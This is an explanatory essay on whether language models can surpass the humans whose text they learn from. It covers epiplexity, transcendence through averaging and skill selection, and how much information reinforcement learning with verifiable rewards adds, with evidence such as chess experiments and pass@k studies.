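Deterministic processing can't add information in the classical sense, yet self-play and synthetic data can make models better. To study this, researchers used cellular automata, which are rows of on-or-off cells that update according to a fixed rule about each cell and its two neighbors. They trained networks to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates. Under rule 15, the networks learned the pattern quickly and had nothing further to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress because the results looked like noise. Under rule 54, they kept improving as training went on, which indicates high epiplexity. All three rules are about equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, so the same amount of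 computation can produce learnable structure, noise or a trivial pattern. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) applies this to models that generate their own training tasks, which need to be neither too simple nor too hard for the current model.

None of this breaks the data-processing inequality. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) describes computation as creating information under a related measure, predictive V-information, in violation of the classical inequality. "Violation" is misleading because the inequality is a theorem about mutual information, and a different quantity can increase without contradicting it.

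The order of the data also affects what a model has to learn, although in classical theory two items carry the same total information whichever comes first. A model that reads two large primes only has to learn multiplication to predict their product, while a model that reads the product first has to factor it to predict the primes. Finzi and colleagues found a milder effect in records of online chess games. They trained some networks on the moves followed by the final board, and others on the final board followed by the moves. Putting the board first made the games harder to predict and raised the estimated epiplexity. After further training, the board-first networks were about equal to the others at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging who was ahead in a position.

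The remaining conflict bears most directly on the imitation limit. In pre-training, the distribution that produced the text has the lowest possible average loss, so a perfectly trained base model would write exactly as its sources do. Finzi and colleagues dispute the argument that a model trained on human text therefore can't become more intelligent than humans. Predicting text can take abilities that producing it doesn't. They quote an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, in which a model has to predict the murderer's name near the end of a detective story by working out who did it from the clues. The author may have picked the murderer first and written the clues afterward.

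They also tested this on data whose source they knew exactly. A simple program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities. The program had the whole table, so it never had to infer anything, but the network was given only part of it. To predict well, the network had to estimate the missing probabilities from the sequence so far. Its final loss matched what a predictor could achieve by doing this, so it had learned a procedure that was absent from the program that generated its training data.

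Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells, illustrates how this could happen on a larger scale. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbors, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. With enough computation, an observer can predict the grid a thousand steps ahead by applying the rule a thousand times. An observer without enough computation for that does better by learning about the patterns that emerge, such as "gliders" that travel across the grid, and what happens when they collide. That knowledge takes far more bits to write down than the rule. Finzi and colleagues haven't proved that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of emergence, but they found the expected behavior in rule 54, a one-dimensional cellular automaton. Networks that predicted the final row without working through the intermediate steps learned more structure as their compute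 grew. Past a certain level of compute, networks that did work through those steps performed better, probably because they had found the short exact rule, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply.

That drop means epiplexity doesn't measure ability, since the stronger predictor had learned less structure. It measures how much structure a model has learned, and that structure may be irrelevant to a new task. Finzi and colleagues don't claim that high epiplexity guarantees success on new tasks, and their evidence that it helps consists of correlations, such as the chess result. Their findings also don't establish that a model can reach superhuman intelligence. A model that solves detective stories has an ability that the author didn't need in order to write them, but many human readers have it too.

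Their framework does contain something close to a numerical version of the limit claim. If training losses keep following the power laws that researchers have observed so far, the estimated epiplexity of a dataset of $\mathcal{D}$ tokens approaches a maximum even as computation grows without limit:

$$S_\infty(X) = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta} D_0^{\beta}\, \mathcal{D}^{1-\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ and $D_0$ are constants that describe how quickly loss falls with more data. With an illustrative $\beta$ of 0.3, ten times as much data raises the maximum about fivefold. On this estimate, a model can learn only a limited amount of structure from a fixed body of text. But that limit doesn't translate into a maximum level of skill, since AlphaZero became superhuman from a set of rules that fits on a few pages.

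### A test of 26 models

Existing models may be far from extracting everything their inputs contain. Zenil and colleagues tested this in a setting simple enough to allow exact calculations, as part of an argument about whether language models approximate Solomonoff induction. This is an ideal method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight, with a program of length $\ell$ bits weighted in proportion to $2^{-\ell}$. No computer can carry it out in full. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) explains that the method's average extra loss per symbol, compared with a predictor that knows the true source, is guaranteed to shrink as data accumulates.

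To get a version they could compute, Zenil and colleagues listed 177,591 short programs that generate sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2, and weighted them by length. They added a much cruder predictor to the mixture, the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, which predicts the next digit only from how often each digit has appeared. If seven of the first ten digits are 0, it assigns a probability of about 65 percent to the next digit being 0. It doesn't favor simple explanations and can't detect even an alternating pattern.

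A mixture never does much worse than any of its components. If the crude code has a weight of 0.10, the mixture gives every sequence at least a tenth of the probability the crude code gives it. The mixture's total loss can therefore exceed the crude code's by at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits, however long the sequence is.

None of the 26 model checkpoints (saved versions of trained models) stayed within that margin. Zenil and colleagues compared each checkpoint with the crude code on the sequence where the checkpoint did worst after 24 digits. The best checkpoint was 4.5 bits behind, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. A gap of 36.5 bits means the model gave the digits that appeared a probability about 100 billion times lower than simple counting did. Over 256 digits, three of the best checkpoints settled at a roughly constant 7 to 13 bits behind, as a mixture would if it gave the crude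 code a smaller weight, while three others kept falling further behind.

The information limit can't explain these failures, because the digits were in the input and a program of a few lines could have used them better. At least on their worst sequences, the models fell well short of what their inputs allowed. The figures don't show how the models do on typical sequences, or how far they were from perfect extraction, since the crude code is a weak baseline. And the test concerns digits in the prompt, so it is poor evidence of how much the models had extracted from their training data.

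The setup also gave the models little chance to use their abilities. Zenil and colleagues read the probabilities for the next digit directly, so a model couldn't first reason in writing or run a program to count the digits. They discarded any probability that a model gave to other tokens, which came to as much as 83 percent for one checkpoint. Comparisons with an ideal predictor can also be hard to interpret. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) introduces another such benchmark, but reports no system that scores highly on it without access to the answers.

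The checkpoints had between 0.8 billion and 35 billion parameters, so the results are not direct evidence about much larger frontier systems. They don't support an extrapolation either, because the best result came from a 27-billion-parameter model and the worst from one with 31 billion. On a separate measure of how much models favor simple explanations, one family moved toward the ideal mixture as its models grew and another moved away from it, and much of the apparent improvement vanished when the researchers put a space after each digit. Zenil and colleagues conclude that they have not established an effect of scale in either direction. They didn't test the two frontier systems they call Fable and Astra, but they consider them better candidates for this kind of reasoning because, they say, those systems also construct explicit programs and models.

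## How a model can outperform the people whose text it learned from

*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* describes the argument for the imitation limit as a common one, and its author admits to having been confused about it for a long time. Premise by premise, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Pre-training rewards a model only for matching the probabilities of its training text.
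2. People wrote that text.
3. A perfectly trained model would therefore write as those people do.
4. A system that writes exactly as a group of people do can't outperform the ablest of them.
5. So the ablest human writer is the ceiling.

A version of this is a theorem. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, define transcendence as a model performing better than every source of its training data, judged by the sources' own goal, such as winning at chess. Suppose $k$ experts answer the same mix of questions and each writes an equal share of the text. A perfect imitator $\hat f$ gives every answer the average of the probabilities that the experts $f_1, \dots, f_k$ give it. Its expected score $R$ is then the average of theirs:

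$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the imitator never beats the best expert.

The theorem makes three strong assumptions, though: the model uses its learned probabilities unchanged, every expert is equally likely to write about every question, and every test question is of a kind that appears in the training text. The informal argument also assumes that text contains only what its writers could have worked out. Real models and real text violate all of these assumptions, and each violation gives a model a different way to outperform its sources.

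### Averaging out errors

Suppose eleven authors answer the same yes-or-no questions, and each is right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. A model that copies one of them at random is also right 70 percent of the time. A model that always gives the majority's answer is right whenever at least six of the eleven are:

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k}\, 0.7^k \, 0.3^{11-k} \approx 0.92$$

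Lowering the sampling temperature turns a model that reproduces the mix of answers in its training text into one that nearly always gives the most common answer. If eight authors say yes and three say no, a perfect imitator gives "yes" a probability of 8/11, or 73 percent. At a temperature of 0.1, the odds of "yes" rise to about 18,000 to 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that a low enough temperature produces transcendence if and only if always choosing the most probable answer would.

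*Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* compares a model's ability to outperform its human sources to a contest that Francis Galton studied in 1906. In the contest, 787 people at a fair guessed the weight of an ox. Their median guess was 1,207 pounds, less than 1 percent above the true weight of 1,198.

Averaging doesn't remove errors that the authors share. Suppose all eleven believe the same myths on 20 percent of the questions and are each right 87.5 percent of the time on the rest. Each author is still right 70 percent of the time overall, but the majority is right only about 80 percent of the time, and adding a million more authors like them wouldn't raise that figure. On questions that most people get wrong, voting lowers accuracy. If eleven independent authors are each right 40 percent of the time, their majority is right only about 25 percent of the time.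 A commenter on *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* objects that shared bias could account for most human error, in which case averaging would achieve little.

A majority also may not beat the best individual. If one of the original eleven authors were right 98 percent of the time, the majority would be right about 95 percent of the time, so the model would be more accurate than the other ten authors but less accurate than that one.

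### A test with chess games

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess, using games people played on the website Lichess in 2023. They trained three small language models, with 50 million parameters each, to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The models were given no board and no rules. They trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. Each model then played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and the results were used to calculate its rating.

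At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached a rating of around 1500. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 1500 should score about 95 percent against one rated 1000, so the first model played much better than anyone whose games it was trained on. As the theory predicted, the models outperformed the players in their training data only at low temperatures.

The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the 1000 model's chance of playing Stockfish's preferred move from about 23 percent to 30 percent, but the estimated probability of winning rose by an average of only about 2 percentage points per position. This makes sense if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and then blunder at a critical moment. Different players blunder in different ways, so a low temperature, which favors the most common move,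 makes the model less likely to repeat their blunders.

The model trained on players up to 1500 gained nothing. Zhang and colleagues think its sources were too alike. In positions that occurred often enough to measure, players' moves varied less in the 1300 dataset than in the 1000 dataset, and least in the 1500 dataset. On this account, a 1000-rated player is something like a 1500-rated player who makes extra random mistakes. But 1500-rated players largely share the weaknesses that hold them back, so the same description doesn't fit them relative to 2000-rated players. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on three datasets and a measure that leaves out most of the middle game, where nearly every position is unique.

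The experiment refutes the imitation limit as a general rule, but it also suggests that averaging stops helping fairly early, since the successful models were still weaker than Stockfish's lowest level, rated about 1550. Zhang and colleagues also found that several language models answered reading-comprehension questions better at low temperatures, so noise removal also helps outside chess. They state, however, that their results are not evidence of novel abstract reasoning or of solutions that a human expert couldn't have devised.

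### Choosing the right expert for each question

People don't write equally about everything. Imagine a lawyer and a doctor who are each right 90 percent of the time in their own field and 50 percent of the time in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of legal and medical questions, each scores 70 percent. If each of them wrote equally about both fields, a perfect imitator would score 70 percent too. But suppose the lawyer writes 90 percent of the legal text and the doctor 90 percent of the medical text. The imitator then scores

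$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.86$$

in both fields, and it beats both of its sources without any change in temperature. If each of them instead wrote 90 percent of the text in the *other* person's field, the imitator would score only 54 percent.

How accurate a model is on a subject depends heavily on who writes about it. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) argues that language models work so well only because people tend to write about what they know. A model learns to answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about insects like an entomologist. But it also learns to answer questions about astrology like an astrologer, and it could do worse than the average person on subjects such as conspiracy theories, where the people who write the most may be the least accurate.

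In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this mechanism, which they call skill selection, and averaging, which they call skill denoising. They used a knowledge graph, a network in which each point is an entity, such as a person or place, and each link is a fact connecting two entities. They took the graph's structure from the public database Wikidata but gave all the entities fictional names so that a pre-trained model couldn't already know the answers. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, wrote short paragraphs about the entities. The researchers then trained a language model on these paragraphs and tested it by having it complete individual facts.

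In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random share of the graph and made independent errors about the rest. With 100 experts who each knew only 20 percent of the facts, the model got over 80 percent right at low temperature but stayed close to the experts' own level at a temperature of 1. A vote can succeed even when 80 percent of the voters are wrong because, unlike in the yes-or-no case, there are many possible wrong answers. About 20 of the 100 experts agree on the true answer, while the other 80 are spread across dozens of false ones.

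To test skill selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the graph into 5,000 areas of expertise. Each expert knew as little as 1 percent of all the facts, and a setting controlled how closely the experts kept to the areas they knew. With enough experts who mostly kept to their areas, the model got nearly everything right, but its accuracy fell as the experts strayed. The experiment only covered experts who strayed a little, so the case where people write mainly about what they don't know remains theoretical.

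Skill selection is probably the most important mechanism for the claim that a model can surpass nearly all humans. A model that answers each question as the right specialist would has expertise in far more fields than one person has time to master, even if it is no better at law than a lawyer. This supports the claim more directly for knowledge than for abilities such as long-term planning or memory, which a model can't acquire this way.

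Cunningham distinguishes several meanings of "superhuman" that are easy to confuse in this example. A model is superhuman in his "strong" sense if it makes smaller errors across a set of questions than the best single human, and in his "super-strong" sense if it beats whichever human is best at each question. He thinks imitation easily achieves the strong sense through averaging and specialization, but that the super-strong sense requires something more.

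### Combining knowledge that no one person has

Cunningham gives a small formal example. Three unknown quantities, $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, determine the answers to every question. To put numbers on it, let them be 5, 2 and 1. The first person has observed two results:

$$w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 8 \qquad w_1 - w_2 + w_3 = 4$$

Subtracting one from the other shows that $w_2 = 2$, but this person can't find $w_1$ and $w_3$ separately. The second person has also observed that the total is 8, and that $w_1 + w_2 - w_3 = 6$. This gives $w_3 = 1$, but not the separate values of $w_1$ and $w_2$. Neither person can work out $w_1 - w_2 - w_3$. A model that learns from both people's records has enough information to find all three quantities and give the right answer, 2. The model has only the information that the two people had between them, so the information limit still holds.

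Abreu and colleagues call this skill generalization, and it was much harder to achieve than the other two. They asked questions that required two linked facts, such as "Who is the mayor of the town where this person was born?" For the test questions, some experts knew the birthplace and others knew the mayor, but none knew both. The model, a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, had learned nearly all the single facts. After training on 80,000 two-step examples in which one expert knew both facts, it answered 34 percent of the new questions correctly. Guessing based on which answers were common would have scored 20 percent.

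More examples helped steadily, which suggests that variety in how facts combine is what matters in the data here. Describing the single facts in more varied wording raised accuracy to 37 percent, while letting the model write down the intermediate fact before answering raised it to over 60 percent. Abreu and colleagues note that writing down the steps turns the problem back into skill selection, because at least one expert knew each step. Their preliminary tests suggested that larger models would do only a little better on two-step questions when they had to answer immediately. A model allowed to reason in writing can therefore combine its sources' knowledge much better than its immediate answers indicate.

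Cunningham looked for a real question that a language model could answer and no human could, but as of 2023 he hadn't found a clear example. One of his nearest cases was GPT-3, which performed reasonably well in Catalan even though Catalan made up only 0.02 percent of its training text. GPT-3 could presumably answer some questions in Catalan whose answers no Catalan speaker knew.

### Text that records more than its writers knew

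People often write down things that they couldn't have predicted. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of the planets in the late 1500s. Johannes Kepler later discovered from those records that planets move in ellipses, which Brahe never worked out. Suppose a model were trained to predict each position of Mars that Brahe was about to write in his journal. Mars sometimes appears to move backward across the sky. A model that could tell when this would happen would have a lower loss, so training would favor parameters that captured the real motion of the planets, even though Brahe didn't understand it.

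Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, gives more cases like Sutskever's detective story, in which a text is harder to predict than to write. A scientist can report an experiment's result without having been able to foresee it, and a reporter can do the same with the day's news. A hash function turns a text into a short string of characters by a calculation that is easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. Anyone can make a list of hashes, each followed by the text that produced it, but predicting the text from the hash requires reversing the calculation. Yudkowsky adds that an actress who can work out exactly which errors someone will make, and then plays them on stage, needn't be prone to those errors herself.

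Game records are a simpler case. The internet contains many games that Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any person, has played against itself. The people who posted those games couldn't have chosen the moves, but a model would need to play about as well as Stockfish to predict them accurately. This isn't strictly transcendence, because Stockfish is one of the sources, but it shows that text posted by people can contain evidence of more skill than any person has.

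A model with such knowledge might not reveal it in ordinary conversation. Cunningham compares asking a model where Venus will be on June 16 with having it continue the sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be". The question leads the model to answer as a person would, while continuing the sentence leads it to predict what someone would actually see, which could reveal a pattern in the records that no astronomer has noticed.

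A serious objection to this argument is that a task's difficulty is a poor guide to what a system will learn from it. For example, in a version of rock-paper-scissors where each player sees the opponent's move in advance but in encrypted form, perfect play is extremely hard because it requires breaking the encryption. In practice, a trained player would just win a third of the time. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes people as predictors of their next sense data, which implies that human brains also face a prediction task with no upper limit, yet no human has become infinitely intelligent as a result.

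The objection works against Yudkowsky's stronger conclusions, such as that it would be surprising if models ended up thinking as humans do. It doesn't refute the narrower claim, defended by commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, that the training objective still rewards improvement after a model reaches human level. That claim is enough to refute the imitation argument in principle, but it leaves open how much of the available improvement a real model finds.

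The evidence on that question is mixed. Language models are already better than people at predicting the next word, but *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) links this to memorized facts and an unusually good short-term memory, neither of which requires deep insight. The Brahe example has less support. In a note to their own page, Yudkowsky and Soares mention studies in which models trained on orbital trajectories failed to apply Newtonian mechanics, so rewarding a model for finding the law evidently doesn't guarantee that it will.

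### How far beyond the ablest people

The best case for a ceiling is that most of these mechanisms work, but only up to a point. In *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*, Roger Dearnaley argues that a base model learns to simulate the human-like authors in its training text. An enormous model could portray an average person with superhuman accuracy, but that character would still be average. To get something smarter than those authors, a developer has to make the model extrapolate beyond its data, which includes a small amount of text by people with IQs of up to about 160 and none by anyone with an IQ of 1,000. Dearnaley guesses that a model could "probably" extrapolate to an IQ of 180, "maybe" 200 and "perhaps" 220, and he allows 240 for the sake of argument.

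He expects the early part of this extrapolation to be easy, since a somewhat smarter author would solve the same problems faster, make fewer mistakes and have more skills. It is hard to extrapolate to problems that nobody in the training text could solve. It is harder still to extrapolate how several such new abilities would combine, or what a genius would achieve after growing up among equals and building on earlier geniuses' work. He thinks going much further would require a new and very expensive body of text written by the smarter simulated authors.

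Dearnaley's figures are guesses, and he acknowledges that such high IQs may not mean much. But even his lowest guess would put the ceiling far above the threshold. IQ scores have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so the 99th percentile is about 135, and on a bell curve only about 1 person in 20 million would reach 180.

A commenter on his essay argues that an accurate model of authors isn't enough to predict their text. What people post a year from now will depend on politics and economics, and what physicists publish will depend on physics, so a model gains from understanding those things better than the authors do. As in the Brahe argument, training may reward this understanding without producing it. Another commenter says that developers can train particular abilities, such as reasoning about probabilities, well past the normal human level. Dearnaley agrees about narrow abilities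 but doubts that this would make a model much smarter in general.

Toby Ord, in his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, expects models that learn heavily from human text to improve more slowly beyond the top of the human range, where they run out of better techniques to copy, but he doesn't expect a fixed ceiling. He compares this to a poor country that grows quickly by adopting existing technology, then more slowly once it has to invent its own. The chess results fit this pattern because the gain from averaging disappeared as the sources improved. Skill selection may lose less of its benefit as sources improve, because the best people in different fields still know different things.

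The slowdown should be sharper if a model reaches good conclusions mainly by reproducing the reasoning steps that people write down, because its progress then depends on having good steps to reproduce. If it has instead learned about the world directly from records like Brahe's, there is no special reason for its progress to slow at the top of the human range.

In reply to the argument that a model is bounded by its training text, Yudkowsky and Soares say that students can surpass their teachers. A student can learn a teacher's methods and carry them out faster and with fewer mistakes, or put them to new uses. IBM's Deep Blue beat its own programmers at chess by considering how the game might continue, as they did, but much faster and more accurately. Small differences in error rate can matter a lot over many steps. Someone who gets each step of an argument right 99 percent of the time will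 complete a 100-step argument without error about 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, the figure is about 90 percent. So some problems that seem to Dearnaley to need a new kind of mind may only need a very reliable mind of the existing kind.

Their other example, AlphaGo, is weaker evidence about imitation. DeepMind's program became better at Go than the best human players, but it learned by playing against itself as well as by studying many human games. More recent cases have the same problem. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in early 2025 that language models were "not quite there yet", and later added a note that AI systems had begun to produce novel mathematics. By then, leading models had also trained on problems with checkable answers, so their results don't show how far imitation alone would have taken them.

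## What reinforcement learning adds to what text supplies

The first premise of the imitation argument is false for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because this training rewards a model for passing a verifier's check rather than for matching human text. A verifier, such as a unit test or a proof checker, doesn't depend on the model's own judgment. If the model happens to find a working method that nobody has written down, training makes the model more likely to use it.

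### Why a verdict is new information

Suppose a model writes a 200-line program and a computer runs it against a set of tests. The training text can't contain the result, because the program didn't exist until the model wrote it. The result also depends on what the program does, regardless of what people believe about programs. If every programmer on the internet shared a misconception, training on more of their text would strengthen it in the model, but programs that relied on it would still fail the tests.

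How much a verdict can add depends on the verifier. Whether a program passes its tests or a proof is valid follows from rules the model may already know. Such a verdict eases the compute limit by providing the result of a calculation the model might not have managed. But like the results of AlphaZero's games, it adds no facts about the outside world. A laboratory experiment can add such facts, including ones that can't be determined even from all existing text.

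Many mathematical verifiers just compare the model's final answer with one that someone has already worked out, so the model gets a little of what that person knew from each verdict. The model may still find a better way to reach the answer than the person did, but these verifiers only work on problems whose answers are already known.

### Counting the bits

In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord estimates how much information a model can gain from each stage of training. At the start of pre-training, a model can learn at most about 16 bits from each token of text, because that is how many bits it takes to pick one token out of 50,000 to 100,000. Once the model has learned how common each token is, the figure falls to about 11 bits. When it can use the context well, the next token is fairly predictable and provides perhaps 3 bits. As a rough check, Ord assumes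 that GPT-4 has about a trillion parameters, or 30 trillion bits of storage, and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, which gives 3 bits of storage per token, in line with his estimate.

In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the model gets at most 1 bit of information per attempt, however long the attempt is. Reasoning models write more than 10,000 tokens on a hard problem, so they gain less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. Ord guesses that an attempt at a long agent task, such as software work that would take a person about an hour and a half, uses about a million tokens, which gives less than 1 bit per million tokens. A million tokens of ordinary text would offer around 3 million bits.

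Even the single bit is a maximum. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the verdict carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, which reaches 1 only when success and failure are equally likely. A verdict that nearly always comes out the same way is hardly worth having. For a question with a one-token answer, it is easy to compare this with simply showing the model the right answer, which carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits:

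| Chance of success | Average information in a verdict | Information in the correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 percent | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 10 percent | 0.47 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 1 percent | 0.08 bits | 6.6 bits |
| 0.1 percent | 0.01 bits | 10 bits |

An untrained model choosing at random among 100,000 tokens would gain about 0.0002 bits from each right-or-wrong verdict, compared with nearly 17 bits from seeing the answer. Low success rates also tend to rise by multiples rather than by fixed amounts. If getting from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes as much computation as getting from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, a model that started from nothing would spend most of its training succeeding so rarely that it learned almost nothing from each verdict. Developers therefore apply reinforcement learning to models that pre-training has already made fairly capable, and they try to choose problems that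 the current model solves some of the time.

The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) collects several objections to this count, including Rishabh Agarwal's point that confirming a very rare good solution should change a model more than confirming a common one. This is correct, since a success that had a one-in-a-million chance carries about 20 bits, compared with 3.3 for a one-in-ten success. But it takes around a million attempts to get one, so the average per attempt stays tiny. Susan Zhang objects that the figure of 1 bit per attempt comes from using pass-or-fail rewards at the end, and that rewards for intermediate steps could supply more. Ord agrees that scoring partial success would raise the maximum, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score.

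*LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines Lab, reports an experiment that fits the low count well. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves a model's parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. The experiment applied reinforcement learning to Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, using about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. Each attempt was marked right or wrong, so the training supplied at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The smallest possible adapter has about 3 million parameters, which should be ample, and training it worked as well as training the whole model. On large sets of worked examples, where every token carries information, small adapters ran out of capacity and fell behind full training.

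### Few bits, but about the goal

Reinforcement learning works surprisingly quickly given how little information verdicts carry. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model, for 150 steps. Each step used 128 problems with 8 attempts at each, so the model received 153,600 verdicts. Its single-attempt score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 34.5 percent to 74.4 percent. At 3 bits per token, all those verdicts contain about as much information as a short novel, and nobody would expect training on that much text to double a model's mathematics score.

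The best explanation is that text and verdicts on solutions provide information about different things. Most of the information in a page of text concerns the author's exact choice of words, and a model can get better at predicting those words without getting any better at mathematics. A verdict concerns only whether the solution is right. Pre-training supplies far more bits, but nearly all of them are irrelevant to a particular task, whereas the few bits from verdicts all push the model toward success at that task.

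A capable base model also has little left to learn. It already knows algebra and English, so it only needs to use certain habits more often, such as checking a result before answering. A few thousand bits of relevant information might be enough for that, but they would be far too few for learning English from scratch. Part of the improvement in Yue and colleagues' experiment may have come from the model learning to present its answers properly, since base models often produce badly formatted or nonsensical responses.

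All of this is consistent with Ord's arithmetic, and he makes a similar point when he says that knowing whether you succeeded is nearly always useful, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board isn't. The disagreement is about how much one can predict from the count. Ord thinks a ratio as large as a million probably has practical consequences, and he guesses that they will take the form of a loss of breadth. DeepMind's early game-playing agents became superhuman at the games they trained on, but its superhuman Go player couldn't have beaten a child at tic-tac-toe. Pre-training covers everything people write about, so each new model used to have abilities that its developers hadn't expected. Ord expects fewer such surprises as more training goes into verifiable tasks.

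The account based on well-aimed bits leads to the same expectation. If verdicts on a model's attempts improve it only at what they measure, its abilities will advance quickly where developers have built good tasks and slowly elsewhere. On both accounts, reinforcement learning depends on a strong base model and improves abilities unevenly.

The later steps of Yue and colleagues' experiment provide some evidence that the gains were narrow. Between steps 150 and 450, the model's single-attempt score on its own training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent. Its score rose only from 25.1 to 28.3 percent on unseen problems from the same collection, and from 74.4 to 76.3 percent on MATH500. There were just 2,000 training problems, so by step 450 the model had trained on each one almost 30 times on average, and a larger collection would presumably have helped. The experiment also stayed within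 mathematics, so it provides little evidence about whether training on mathematics makes a model better at law.

### Rare solutions and pass@k

A low success rate looks like inability in an ordinary test. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in every 1,000 tries. Anyone who gives it a single attempt will almost certainly see it fail, but in 1,000 independent attempts the chance of at least one success is

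$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

If reinforcement learning raised a model's success rate on a problem to 90 percent, the model would appear to have gained an ability, although it could already find the solution.

To tell these cases apart, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts is correct. They normally draw a larger number of samples, $n$, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of $k$ would include at least one of them:

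$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If one of four samples is correct, pass@2 is $1 - 3/6$, or 50 percent. Averaging pass@$k$ over all the problems in a test gives the share the model can be expected to solve within $k$ tries.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. For example, a base model might solve one problem on 20 percent of attempts and another on 2 percent. Training might then raise the first rate to 90 percent and lower the second to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt would rise from 11 percent to 45 percent. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

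### Evidence that the base model sets the limit

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in nearly everything they tested, including mathematics, programming and problems with images. For mathematics, they compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning, mainly Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and one Llama model with 8 billion. They drew up to 1,024 samples per problem. The trained models did better with a few attempts, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

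The trained models also solved few problems that their base models did not. A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model did not solve.

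Lucky guesses are a concern with this method because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random 1,024 times would have about a 64 percent chance of hitting the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On an easier set of school problems, 24 of the 25 hardest problems that the base model solved had at least one sound solution. On the AIME, 5 of 6 did, leaving out one ambiguous case. In one of the printed solutions, the base model calculates that a negative number of residents own four items, identifies this as impossible, and eventually reaches the correct answer, 73. The base model was therefore already going back to fix mistakes before any reinforcement learning. Lucky guesses are less of a concern for the programming results, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by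 chance.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning of the kind studied mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. But reliability matters a lot when nobody can pick the right answer out of 256 candidates. On unseen problems, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 69 percent within 256 attempts, while versions trained with six different algorithms solved only 24 to 28 percent in a single attempt. Closing the rest of that gap would be a large improvement, even if the model gained no ability that the base model lacked.

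Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, which trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one. Distillation did raise the whole pass@k curve above the base model's. The student model received thousands of tokens of worked reasoning, which contained much more new information than a list of verdicts does.

### Why a missing solution is so hard to find

A theoretical result helps to explain the limit. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study a simplified language model that must produce one particular sequence of $N$ tokens, choosing each from $k$ options. If the base model already produces the right sequence with probability $\alpha$, then the number of verdicts needed to bring the error on such problems down to $\varepsilon$ is roughly proportional to

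$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ measures how clearly the model's internal features separate right tokens from wrong ones. A starting probability of 1 in 1,000 is manageable. But if the base model is no better than random guessing, $\alpha$ is $1/k^N$, and the number of verdicts can grow exponentially with the length of the answer.

A combination lock with 20 dials of 10 digits each works in the same way. If the only feedback is whether the lock opens, there are $10^{20}$ combinations to try. If each dial clicks at the right digit, 200 tries are enough. A process reward is like the click, because it indicates after every token whether the answer is still on track. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that with such a reward, the number of verdicts needed grows only in proportion to $N$ times $k$ in the worst case.

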